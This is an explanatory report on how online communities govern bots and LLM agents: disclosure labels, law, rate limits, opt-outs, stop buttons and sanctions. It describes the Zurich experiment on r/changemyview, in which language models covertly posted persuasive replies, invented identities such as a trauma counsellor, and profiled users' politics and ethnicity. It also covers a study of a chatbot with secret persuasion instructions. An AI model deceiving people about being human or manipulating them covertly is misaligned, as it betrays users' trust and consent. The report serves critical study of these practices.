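The best-known case of undisclosed automation on Reddit began in November 2024 in r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The forum's rules require disclosure of bots and AI-generated content, but over four months researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models without telling members, moderators or Reddit.

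The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. A program selected suitable posts and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the winning reply appeared after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. The conditions differed in what the models had to work with:

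| Condition | Basis for the reply | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The post and a guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | A model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Ordinary members' direct replies to posts | 2.7% | 2–3% |

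To personalise replies, a model examined up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the instructions for this step, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Personalisation was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but the difference between 18.0% and 16.8% is far too small to show that it made the replies more persuasive.

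The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that had not since been deleted. Users may delete a post because of the replies they get, so the remaining posts may not be representative. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is lower than the rate for any of the three conditions. These totals may include follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts, so they don't refute the draft, but they show that the result depends on which comments one counts. The human baseline came from members who chose which posts to answer. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that some of the accounts that awarded deltas may have been bots.

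A later experiment found that a chatbot changed people's views more by arguing openly than by arguing covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some participants a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, the participants' views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted views by 0.36, about ten times as much. The participants knew throughout that they were using a chatbot, so the study doesn't test the effect of hiding that, as the Zurich team did. But it shows that a model can influence people considerably without hiding what it is doing, so the case for labels in a forum like r/changemyview doesn't have to rest on the Zurich team's persuasion rates.

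A better argument is that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and the accounts misrepresented who was speaking. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 of the experiment's 34 accounts and found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its decisions on identity. According to the moderators, the invented speakers included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

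Even with the archive, Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell which model had written which comment. They argue that platforms cannot rely on disclosure alone and need independent audits of how AI systems build credibility. An App label on these accounts would have made their claims of personal experience much less believable, but it would not have revealed that a program had searched members' posting histories for their ethnicity and politics.

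The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment was over. The moderators informed the members on 26 April in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They locked the comments but left them up so that members could read them in context. They also filed a complaint with the university, asking it to oppose publication, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum's members.

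The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. 404 Media reported that the university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but considered the risks minimal, and at first defended publication. After the public criticism, the researchers decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also apologised and permanently stopped using the data. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with the communities concerned.

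Reddit banned all the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team.

The experiment also harmed people who had not argued with its accounts. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Gilbert, the research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Members who suspect every stranger of being a bot have less reason to reply to real people.

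A rule that covered only bots might not have applied to the experiment. A researcher reviewed each comment before it was posted, so the team could have argued that a person decided on every action and that the accounts were not bots. The moderators didn't need to settle this, because their rule also covered undisclosed AI-generated content.

### How people treat an account that says it is a bot

The Zurich researchers had no labelled accounts to compare with their unlabelled ones. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, using a much simpler intervention. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave awards to relatively inexperienced Reddit users in 12 general-interest forums. Each award cost the researchers one dollar and appeared as a badge below the user's post or comment. The recipient also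 got a short message from the sender.

Half of the awards came from an apparent human, whose message began "Hi, Reddit stranger", and half from an account that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each message then gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or a win in a lottery. These eight combinations, plus a control group that received nothing, made nine conditions. The final sample had 2,442 posts and comments, with 263 to 275 in each condition.

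Software also ran the "human" accounts, so recipients were responding to the same automated procedure under two descriptions. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of disclosure.

Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to the apparent human. So few replied to the bot that the researchers could not compare the four reasons it gave for its awards. Neither sender's awards made people post more. In the 12 hours after a lottery award from the bot, recipients made fewer contributions than the control group (*p* = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (*p* = 0.009).

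This apparent backfire is weak evidence. Oda and colleagues had planned to use the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run many tests, but they reported uncorrected values. Correcting only for the eight comparisons between a type of award and the control group, on a single measure, would require the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, but it was 0.009. The difference in replies is more useful for judging labels because replies are a direct response to the sender.

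Oda and colleagues conclude that transparent labels are imperative, although they did not disclose that their own "human" accounts were automated. They had ethical approval but did not obtain participants' consent, and planned to explain the experiment in a public Reddit post when the study was published. Reddit had withdrawn the function that let outside apps give awards, so the team gave them using a program that clicked through the website in an ordinary browser. Six months into the experiment, Reddit "shadow banned" two of the "human" accounts, hiding their activity from other users, but the others continued without disruption.

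### Do labels only burden honest operators?

For an operator who wants conversation, the lower reply rate is a real drawback of disclosure. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* reports similar trouble on YouTube. The site removed many of the agent's first comments, and the researchers suspected that this was because the comments contained links or openly said they came from a bot. More comments stayed up once the agent left out links and waited several hours between posts. Its profile still identified it as a bot, so the removals may have had little to do with disclosure. One viewer replied only with "CHATGPT" and laughing emojis, and disclosure probably did put some viewers off.

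A spammer avoids these drawbacks by not using a label. Fedi.Tips notes that bad bots usually disguise themselves and leave the "Automated" box unchecked. The objection is therefore that a label rule burdens the operators who cause the least trouble and fails to reveal the accounts members most need to recognise.

The objection is right about who will volunteer for a label, but a label rule also makes concealment itself an offence. Moderators who catch an unlabelled bot don't have to prove that its arguments were false, that its posts were spam or that anyone was harmed. In the Zurich case, the researchers maintained that their comments had done little harm, and the university largely agreed, but the moderators could still object that the accounts had broken a disclosure rule. Without that rule, they would have had to argue about the effects of more than a thousand comments.

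Labels also help readers judge the accounts that don't have them, and they help more when more bot operators comply. In a hypothetical forum with 1,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, an account picked at random has a 10% chance of being a bot. If 80 of the bots are labelled, only 20 of the 920 unlabelled accounts are bots, or about 2%. If just 20 are labelled, 80 of the 980 unlabelled accounts are bots, or about 8%, so readers learn little from a missing label. When most bots are labelled, however, the few that still hide may benefit from the greater trust readers place in unlabelled accounts.

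The threat of punishment deters only operators who expect to get caught and have something to lose. Reddit had removed 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts by the time the moderators published the list, according to Alpert and Adams, but the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers themselves. A political campaign or a seller of fake reviews would be unlikely to tell the moderators. The researchers also had an employer that could warn them, while an anonymous spammer who loses an account can open another. A label rule is therefore worth having even without good detection, but mostly for its effect on honest and moderately careful operators. Communities also need ways to find determined deceivers, such as Reddit's checks on suspected bots.

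Disclosure can be easy for honest operators. Ticking a box or adding a standard template takes a minute, and the label may even help a weather bot or a spam detector if readers associate it with useful services. Requiring every operator to publish a legal name would demand much more, especially on sites where human members may use pseudonyms. Wikipedia asks for the operator's account instead.

### What the law requires

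In the European Union, disclosure has also been a legal duty since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that, under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of AI systems designed to interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious. The law firm CMS (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission and national authorities have begun enforcing the rules, according to CADE Project's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* (2026).

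The duty fits online communities only loosely. It falls on the provider, broadly whoever develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If a volunteer assembles an agent from a commercial model and free software, it may be unclear who the provider is. An agent that silently edits articles arguably interacts with nobody until it answers a message. A simple script that replaces dead links probably isn't an AI system under the Act, although Wikipedia requires its operator to disclose it.

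California passed a bot disclosure law in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. The law made it illegal to use a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to promote a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. Operators could avoid liability by disclosing the bot clearly and conspicuously. The law applied only to sites with at least ten million monthly visitors from the United States, which excludes a typical Mastodon server. Reddit is large enough, but the law would probably not have covered the Zurich accounts, because they sold nothing and did not set out to influence an election.

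## Limits on speed and on what a bot may do

An approved, clearly labeled bot can still overload a site's servers or the volunteers who check its work. Communities therefore limit how fast bots may work and which jobs they may do, and require them to leave certain pages and people alone. Most numerical limits apply to a single account or program, so they work for a script that makes thousands of edits a day but do little about many slow LLM agents.

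### Speed on Wikipedia

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot should make at most twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster. At that rate, a bot could make 28,800 edits a day. Operators are expected to run bots more slowly on jobs that can wait, such as renaming categories, and to keep high speeds for urgent work, such as undoing vandalism. Bots without the bot flag should also edit more slowly, because their edits appear in the watchlists editors use to follow changes to pages.

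The policy also says that all but the most urgent tasks should run "at a rate that permits review of their edits when necessary". This second standard sets no specific rate and may be much stricter than the first. An editor can skim a hundred identical link repairs in a few minutes, but might need days to check a hundred rewritten paragraphs.

### Waiting for the databases

Twenty edits a minute may be too many when the servers are busy. Wikimedia's sites keep several copies of their databases, and the copies can fall behind when edits arrive quickly. The delay is called lag. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, has a setting called "maxlag" that makes bots hold off until the copies catch up. MediaWiki's *Manual:Maxlag parameter* describes how it works:

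1. The bot attaches a maximum lag to its request, normally five seconds.
2. The server compares this number with the lag of the copy that is furthest behind.
3. If the lag is within the maximum, the server carries out the request.
4. If the lag is higher, the server refuses the request and returns an error message with the current lag and a recommended minimum wait.
5. The bot pauses for at least five seconds and tries again.

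People can keep editing in the meantime. According to the manual, they have priority because rejecting their edits would waste their time. Operators may leave out the setting when a person is waiting for the result.

A log from 29 March 2026 in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* shows a program trying to connect to Wikidata with Pywikibot, a toolkit for writing bots. The program paused for five seconds several times, then gradually lengthened its pauses to 19 seconds. It stopped trying to connect after 15 pauses totaling almost two and a half minutes.

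Other bots had the same trouble for days, because the lag never fell below six seconds and their limit was five. The team responsible blamed heavy use of Wikidata's query service, which keeps its own copy of the data. People could still make large batches of edits with QuickStatements 3.0, a tool that did not use maxlag. One person made about 200,000 edits on each of two days. The developer doubted that the tool was causing the lag, and when the problem returned in May, the lag rose on a day when the tool was little used.

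Whatever the cause, only the bots that obeyed the maxlag rule stopped working. One operator wrote that community members kept asking for fixes to bots that were simply respecting maxlag. The server refuses a request because of lag only if the program includes the maxlag setting, so an operator who leaves it out gets better service than one who follows the manual.

Wikidata also caps editing speed in a way that doesn't depend on cooperation. QuickStatements' developer gave the cap as 90 edits a minute for each user. But the highest figure in the discussion, 203,000 edits in a day, averages 141 a minute, so either the cap had exceptions or some of the edits bypassed it.

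### Caps on requests

A program usually sends several requests for each edit or post, because it also has to read pages. Sites cap these requests mainly to protect their servers.

The Wikimedia Foundation introduced new caps on API requests across all its projects in March and April 2026. According to the announcement in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), automated traffic had been rising since 2024, and about a third of API requests came from programs that did not identify themselves. Wikimedia (2026) lists a limit of 500 requests an hour for a program known only by its internet address and 10,000 for one that logs in, though the foundation was still adjusting the figures that March. Accounts with a bot flag on any Wikimedia wiki are exempt, which gives operators of fast bots a reason to apply for approval.

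The caps also affected some volunteers. One, who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, reported that two tools for describing images had effectively stopped working. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the foundation, replied that the foundation could not tell such tools from commercial scrapers unless the tools logged in.

Reddit limits requests by app. *Reddit API Rate Limits in 2026* (Bundzylo, 2026) gives the limit for free access as 100 requests a minute, averaged over ten minutes to allow short bursts. *Rate Limits*, in the documentation for the RedditWarp software library, gives almost the same limit of 996 requests in ten minutes. Everyone who uses an app shares its allowance, and Reddit's terms forbid developers from registering duplicate apps to get more.

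These figures will soon matter less because Reddit is closing public access to its Data API. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, reports that Reddit set 31 October 2026 as the last day for new access requests. On 12 January 2027 it will begin cutting off apps whose developers have not registered or answered its messages, and in March it will end public access. Bots will then have to run on Reddit's Developer Platform unless their operators have a written agreement with the company. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes a $1 million programme to help developers move.

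On Stack Exchange, a program with a key can make 10,000 requests a day, and one without a key can make only 300. The network drops new requests from any internet address that sends more than 30 a second. This ban typically lasts between 30 seconds and a few minutes, according to Cipher Infoline's *API Limitations*. For milder cases, Stack Overflow's *Throttles* describes a "backoff" field, where the server specifies how many seconds a program must wait before repeating an action. The sites also make members with few points wait longer between posts than established members, whether or not they use software.

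Mastodon's documentation gives a default of 300 requests per account in five minutes.

| Site | Main limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 20 edits a minute without explicit approval | Each bot |
| Wikimedia APIs | 10,000 requests an hour; approved bots exempt | Each logged-in user |
| Reddit | 100 requests a minute, averaged over ten minutes | Each app |
| Stack Exchange | 10,000 requests a day | Each key, used from one internet address |
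| Mastodon | 300 requests in five minutes | Each account |

All of these limits are high for a program that writes. A Reddit app could send 144,000 requests a day, enough to post 14,400 comments even if each one took ten requests.

### Caps on posts

Some fediverse servers limit the number of posts instead, and their limits are far lower. datasci.social's *Clarifying the spam rule* (2025) allows automated accounts one post a day unless the moderators permit more. The server began enforcing this on 10 December 2025, after several new accounts posted automatically and often. Its administrators want to save resources and to keep bots from crowding people out of the local feed, which lists posts by the server's own members.

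A guide for bot makers, *So you want to make a fediverse bot?* (2023), recommends at most three posts a day for bots that make announcements. It allows exceptions for bots whose purpose depends on a more frequent schedule, such as one that imitates Big Ben on the hour. It also advises against posting to the public feeds, because a single bot can fill the page on a server with a few dozen members.

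tucson.social's *Automation Guidelines* instead limit the combined posts of all bots. At least 15 of the last 20 posts in a community should come from people, and any one bot should take less than the remaining quarter to leave room for others. The allowance grows with human activity, so a community where people write 60 posts a day has room for 20 automated ones, however many bots there are. Administrators can approve exceptions, for example for a community devoted to daily programming challenges.

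According to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit began testing a limit in October 2026 that makes anyone who submits much the same content to too many communities wait 12 hours before trying again. This catches a person or script that pastes one advertisement everywhere. An LLM agent can reword the advertisement for each community, so Reddit would have to detect similar meaning as well as similar wording to catch it.

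### Jobs that need a person

Wikipedia also restricts which tasks bots may do. The most important restriction for LLM agents is the ban on unsupervised changes that depend on context, which came up in the dispute over BHGbot's banners. The policy's examples of such changes include converting British spelling to American and marking a phrase as vague or evasive. A script that "corrects" spelling will sooner or later alter a quotation or somebody's name, and its author can't foresee every such case.

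The policy allows exceptions if editors agree to the task and the operator shows that the bot will make no wrong changes, for instance by listing every change before a one-time run. The community can also agree to a task with a known rate of mistakes, as it does for bots that revert vandalism.

Almost everything an LLM agent would do to an article depends on context. A language model handles context far better than a search pattern does, so the original reason for the ban is weaker for an agent than for a script. But the agent's operator still has to meet one of the conditions. The operator could have the agent draft all its changes in advance and publish the list, but someone would then have to read every draft, which would make the agent a tool for assisted editing. Editors could more realistically accept a rate of mistakes for a narrow job with clear right answers than for a broad one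 such as "improve articles about chemistry", where they would first have to agree on what counts as a mistake.

Bots should not assign categories to people. They also should not usually make purely cosmetic edits, meaning changes to a page's code that don't affect readers or how the site runs. These edits do no damage, but each one adds a line to the page's history and may prompt an editor to check it. The rule against cosmetic edits directly protects reviewers' time, which few of the speed limits do.

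Since 2022, most mass-created articles have had to cite at least one independent source that covers the subject in depth. Mass creation also requires approval, with an informal threshold of 25 or 50 pages, but that rule was meant for one operator making many pages. If a hundred people each ask an agent for one new article, each person is far below the threshold.

### HagermanBot and the right to opt out

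Wikipedia's editors can also keep bots away from particular pages. They gained this option after a dispute in December 2006 over a bot that signed other people's comments. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) reconstructs the dispute from Wikipedia's archives.

On Wikipedia's discussion pages, people are supposed to end each comment with a signature, which shows who wrote it and when. Many forget, and other editors used to add the missing signatures by hand. An editor, Hagerman, wrote a bot to do this. A member of the Bot Approvals Group approved it about 24 hours after asking for a demonstration, and nobody else joined the discussion. HagermanBot started on 3 December, signed 790 comments on its first day and made just over 5,000 edits in the next five days.

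Complaints soon followed. Some people were embarrassed when the bot corrected them before they could correct themselves. Others did not want a program to touch their messages. An editor called Sensemaker preferred to sign with a name but no date. The bot treated this as a missing signature, and Sensemaker asked how to make it stop. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes and changed the code. Then another editor argued that discussions need dates, and Hagerman reversed the change.

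The bot's supporters pointed out that it followed a written guideline and that people had been adding signatures for years without protest. They said critics who disliked the guideline should get it changed. The critics replied that occasional correction by a person was different from a program that enforced the guideline on everyone, instantly and without exception. One anonymous editor asked "who gave you the right to do this", and Sensemaker asked the Bot Approvals Group to require a way to opt out.

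On 6 December, an editor called Rich Farmbrough proposed a compromise. Farmbrough thought Hagerman was right about signatures but should still let people opt out, because bots ought to be "better behaved than people" if editors were to tolerate them. Hagerman agreed the next day and created a list of users whose comments the bot would leave alone. Complaints continued, but Hagerman could now answer nearly all of them by pointing to the list.

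About a week later, another bot caused a similar argument. PocKleanBot, which had no approval, left messages asking people to clean up articles they had edited. Its operator objected to contacting only editors who signed up, because the bot would be useless without unsolicited messages. Farmbrough then created a template called "nobots", an invisible marker that anyone can put on a page to tell bots not to edit it. A variant allows only the bots an editor names.

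The template stops a bot only if the bot's program checks for it before saving an edit. HagermanBot began checking on 18 December. When the operator of AzaBot applied for approval two days later, the reviewer asked for the same check and the code for it. The operator published a 75-line function, which programmers soon cut to four lines and translated into five programming languages. Common toolkits later included it by default. Compliance with the template never became compulsory for every bot, but the Bot Approvals Group refused some requests for approval from bots that did not comply, and bots that deliver newsletters had to offer an opt-out.

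Operators of LLM agents could use the same solution. The software around the model can check a page for the template and block the edit, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the model to notice the template and respect it. But the template spread because reviewers asked for it and toolkits included it. An operator who never applies for approval and builds an agent from other software won't encounter those reviewers or toolkits.

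### Asking first

By contrast, fediverse custom, as set out in *So you want to make a fediverse bot?*, allows a bot to contact people only if they have actively consented, for example by following the bot, sending it a code word, or mentioning it in a post with an agreed phrase. Contact includes following people and liking or sharing their posts. On tucson.social, moderators must opt in before a bot works in their community. Administrators can waive this requirement for a bot that has proved useful, but moderators may still opt out. Bots must never vote on other people's posts.

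Useful bots reach fewer people when people must opt in. PocKleanBot's operator had a point about unsolicited messages, since few people would sign up in advance for a reminder they don't know they need. But opting out becomes impractical when there are many bots. An editor annoyed by HagermanBot had to add a name to one list. If a thousand operators each kept their own list, that editor would have to find and sign all of them. A shared marker like "nobots" avoids this for a single page, though somebody still has to place it on every page that needs it.

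The consent rule is easy to apply to an agent that answers when people mention it. An agent that looks for discussions to join breaks the rule with its first reply, even if that reply is polite or helpful.

### A thousand slow agents

The norm of twenty edits a minute is based on the assumption that trouble comes from speed. An LLM agent making 2.3 edits a day, a slow pace like TomWikiAssist's, would need more than 34 years to make the 28,800 edits that the norm permits in a day.

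One agent like this is little trouble for reviewers. Now suppose that there are a thousand, each with its own account. If *N* is the number of agents, *e* the edits each makes in a day and *t* the minutes it takes to check one edit, the daily work for reviewers is:

hours of checking = *N* × *e* × *t* / 60 = 1,000 × 2.3 × 5 / 60 ≈ 190

That would take about 190 volunteers an hour a day each. The load on the servers would be small, since 2,300 edits are a little over 1% of the English Wikipedia's daily total in 2025. The volunteer whose image tools stopped working had single-handedly been making more edits than that.

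The total depends heavily on the assumption that each check takes five minutes. If agents mostly fixed typing errors, a check might take one minute, and the total would fall to 38 hours. If they added paragraphs with several sources each, 15 minutes would be more realistic, and the total would rise to 575 hours. Reviewers could also check only one edit in ten, as they might with a script, but a sample is less useful here because they can infer little from one agent's false sentence about what the other 999 have written.

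Limits per account therefore protect servers but not reviewers. In this example, the norm would allow the thousand accounts a combined 28.8 million edits a day. Reviewers need limits on each operator's activity across all their accounts, or on total activity across all operators.

Which of these works better depends on who runs the agents. If ten operators had a hundred agents each, a cap of 20 edits a day per operator would reduce the total from 2,300 edits to 200, which would take about 17 hours to check. If a thousand people had one agent each, nobody would reach the cap, so only a limit on the total would help.

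If a limit on the total is shared first-come, first-served, careless agents could use it all before a useful one made its first edit. Tucson.social partly addresses this by barring any one bot from filling the entire quota. A community could also limit each operator to, say, 20 unchecked edits at a time, allowing more only as reviewers cleared them. If each edit took five minutes to check, no operator could leave reviewers with more than 100 minutes of work at a time. Good agents would gain little from their record, though, unless reviewers raised the allowance for operators they had come to trust.

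### Operators with many accounts

An operator can escape a per-account limit by opening new accounts, which takes no technical skill. A per-operator limit prevents this only if the site knows which accounts belong to the same operator. The Wikimedia Foundation defines an operator as anyone who deploys software that calls its APIs, even if somebody else wrote it, and forbids operators to circumvent their limits. But if an operator uses a different name and internet address for each account, the accounts look like they belong to unrelated people.

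A limit on total volume also fails if it counts only declared bots. Suppose the last 20 posts in a community on tucson.social include five from labelled bots and 15 that seem to come from people. The community is just within the rule. If undeclared bots wrote ten of those 15, three quarters of the posts are automated. The undeclared bots also make the community look busier, which increases the number of posts that labelled bots may make.

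Limits that apply to everyone work without anyone having to identify which accounts are bots. Stack Exchange makes members with few points wait longer, which slows down a new account whether a person or a bot controls it, and most Wikimedia projects allow logged-out users only eight edits a minute. Each extra account then takes the operator some time. But only a long wait would affect an agent that makes two or three edits a day, and a wait that long would drive away newcomers who wanted to fix a few mistakes in an afternoon.

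## Stopping a bot and withdrawing its permission

The English Wikipedia decides separately whether to stop a bot that exceeds its limits or does damage, whether the bot should keep its approval, and whether its operator has done anything wrong. A useful bot with a bug may need only an hour's pause, and an operator can misuse a bot that works correctly. Reddit, Stack Exchange and Mastodon separate these decisions less clearly because they act mostly on accounts.

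### From a message to a block

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, anyone who notices a minor fault should write to the operator first. Operators should respond to concerns, and everyone else should not panic. This works well when the operator is awake, as when HagermanBot's operator agreed to a change within ten minutes of a request. But a faulty bot making twenty edits a minute, the usual maximum, can make 9,600 edits while its operator sleeps for eight hours.

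Many Wikipedia bots have a stop button on their user page. In a common design, the bot reads a control page before it edits and continues only if the page contains an agreed word. Anyone who can edit the control page can stop the bot by changing the word. A bot with several jobs can have a switch for each, so editors can turn off only the faulty one. Administrators can protect the control page from vandals, but this may also shut out a newcomer who has noticed a fault. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits even if other people can control it.

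Wikipedia's bot policy only suggests a stop mechanism as something operators may wish to add. *Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel, Wiese et al., 2021), a study of bots in software projects, goes further than the policy and states that any member of the community can turn off a Wikipedia bot at any time. A stop button works only if the bot's program checks for it. For an LLM agent, the surrounding software can make this check, as it can for the "nobots" template.

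If a bot has no stop button, or the matter is urgent, editors can ask on the administrators' noticeboard for the bot to be blocked, and they must tell the operator they have asked. Any administrator may block a bot, without first consulting the Bot Approvals Group, if it has no approval, does something its approval doesn't cover, or otherwise breaks the bot policy. Nobody has to show that an unapproved bot's edits were bad, which makes it simple to block an agent like TomWikiAssist.

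The policy recommends an indefinite "soft" block for accounts suspected of running unapproved bots. Unlike an ordinary block, a soft block doesn't affect other accounts that use the same internet address, so the operator can still use their own account to explain what happened and clean up. An indefinite block lasts until an administrator lifts it, which may be the same day.

Administrators can also block people who edit like bots, so they can stop someone who makes many careless edits without proving that the edits were automated. This helps less with an LLM agent that edits slowly.

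### Withdrawing approval and sanctioning the operator

A block does not cancel a bot's approval, so once the operator has fixed the bug, an administrator can lift the block and the bot can resume its task. If the bot works as described but editors no longer want the task done, they can ask for a re-examination on the bots noticeboard. This may end with the approval revoked, the bot flag removed, or new conditions on the bot's work.

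Removing the flag does not in itself stop a bot from editing, although the bot may lose its exemption from the Wikimedia Foundation's caps on API requests.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it does | How the operator can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Anyone who can edit the control page | Pauses the bot or one of its tasks | Discuss the fault, then restart the bot |
| Block | Any administrator | Stops the account from editing | Ask another administrator to lift it |
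| Withdrawal of approval | Bot Approvals Group, after discussion | Ends permission for a task | Appeal on the bots noticeboard or file a new request |
| Removal of the flag | A bureaucrat | Makes edits more visible and restores technical limits | Appeal on the bots noticeboard |
| Ban | The community or the Arbitration Committee | Forbids a person to edit, entirely or in part | Appeal to whichever of them imposed it |

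The Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors, rules on disputes the community has failed to settle. The Bot Approvals Group can take away a bot's task but cannot punish its operator. Under Wikipedia's banning policy, a ban applies to a person, while a block is the technical means of keeping an account from editing. A ban may cover the whole site or only certain pages, topics or contacts with other editors. An operator could lose the right to work on images but continue to write articles.

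People can also use requests for re-examination to pursue a quarrel. In *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Magioladitis 2*, an arbitration case between Wikipedia editors, one bot operator wrote that whenever they had questioned a bot's approval, the community had revoked it. The operator complained that Magioladitis, by contrast, had repeatedly requested reviews of the operator's own bots over minor bugs, and that the community had rejected every request. This is one party's account of a dispute, so it is poor evidence of how often re-examinations succeed. But a bot with many opponents may face repeated reviews even if each complaint is weak.

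Approval also lapses if neither the bot nor its operator has made an edit or other logged action for two years. After a week's notice on the bots noticeboard and the operator's talk page, all the bot's approvals expire and it loses its flag. An operator who returns later has to apply again.

The rule applies only when both the bot and its operator are inactive, so it doesn't cover a bot that keeps running after its operator has left. Editors would have to block or re-examine that bot on the grounds that nobody answers questions about it. The rule also doesn't cover changes to the program. An operator might replace an LLM agent's model several times in two years, and the approval would not lapse as long as the agent kept editing.

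### BetacommandBot and its operator

The case of BetacommandBot shows how long it can take to get from complaints about a bot to a ban on its operator. Wikipedia allows images without a free licence only under narrow conditions, and somebody has to document why each use qualifies. BetacommandBot searched for images that seemed to break these rules, tagged them and notified the uploaders, who generally had seven days to fix the problem before an administrator might delete the image.

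In 2007, the Arbitration Committee removed the administrator rights of the bot's operator, Betacommand, after finding a series of errors that included the misuse of automated tools, but it imposed no other sanction. Betacommand kept running the bot, which challenged tens of thousands of images. Some editors praised this work, but many others complained.

A second case followed in 2008. A draft of the ruling, *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision*, survives on Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. It called much of Betacommand's work commendable but listed several problems:

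- Betacommand had used the bot for several tasks without approval.
- In February 2008, in admitted retaliation for criticism, Betacommand had the bot place about 50 notices on the critic's talk page. The images had nothing to do with that editor.
- People could opt out of the bot's notices only if they gave up "the right to complain about the bots themselves".
- Until recently, the disputed image work had shared an account with the bot's other tasks, which made it harder to stop one without interfering with the others.

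A better trial would not have prevented the 50 notices, because the program did what its operator wanted. The Bot Approvals Group could deal with the unapproved tasks, but the retaliation was a conduct matter outside its authority.

The final ruling was mild. The committee told Betacommand to remain civil and keep the bot within policy, according to the *Arbitration report* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. It also asked the community to consider whether the Bot Approvals Group's procedures needed updating. *Editing restrictions/Archive*, Wikipedia's list of older sanctions, records the committee's warning that further trouble could lead to the "revocation of any user's privilege to use automated tools".

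The trouble continued, and the community banned Betacommand. In July 2009, the committee voted to lift the ban under strict conditions (seresin, 2009, *The Report on Lengthy Litigation*). The restrictions the community imposed over the years included limits on automation. Betacommand had to get approval for large tasks, check each edit before saving it, and make no more than four edits a minute in any ten-minute period. In 2011, the committee also barred Betacommand from any edit that enforced the rules on non-free images.

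None of this settled the dispute, and a third case opened late that year. The Signpost's *Four open cases, proposed decision in Betacommand 3* (2012) reports that in the tenth week the arbitrators' proposals still ranged from a one-year ban to a clean start. They eventually voted 10–6 to ban Betacommand from the whole site for at least a year, about five years after the editor had lost administrator rights. Lord Roem and Zhang (2012), in *Betacommand 3 closed, proposed decision in Civility enforcement, AUSC candidates announced*, report the committee's finding that Betacommand had ignored the earlier restrictions several times and still did not communicate properly with other editors.

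It took so long partly because the bot did work many editors considered necessary. Partial restrictions let the community keep an operator's useful contributions, but someone has to check that the operator complies. The record of an edit shows when it was made, but often not whether a person reviewed it first. Betacommand later complained that the only defence against an accusation of semi-automated editing would be a camera recording the screen.

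The committee faced the same difficulty in May 2012 with Rich Farmbrough, who had proposed the opt-out compromise for HagermanBot and had since been accused of using automation without disclosing it. The Signpost (2012) quotes the arbitrator Kirill Lokshin, who favoured a full ban because "we have no effective means of enforcing" anything less. Another arbitrator, Courcelles, called a ban "too draconian". Only two arbitrators supported a ban to the end, and Farmbrough lost administrator rights instead.

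Lokshin's argument is stronger for an LLM agent than for a person. If Farmbrough had been banned, Wikipedia would have lost everything he wrote by hand, but an agent does no manual work. Editors can block the agent completely and still let its operator edit.

Betacommand returned under other names after the ban, and admitted to using two accounts in a 2017 appeal on *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment*, where the committee considers changes to its rulings. One of them, Werieth, was highly active in 2013 and 2014. An editor who insisted that Werieth was Betacommand was blocked in the resulting dispute, and stayed blocked for some time after administrators had confirmed the editor was right.

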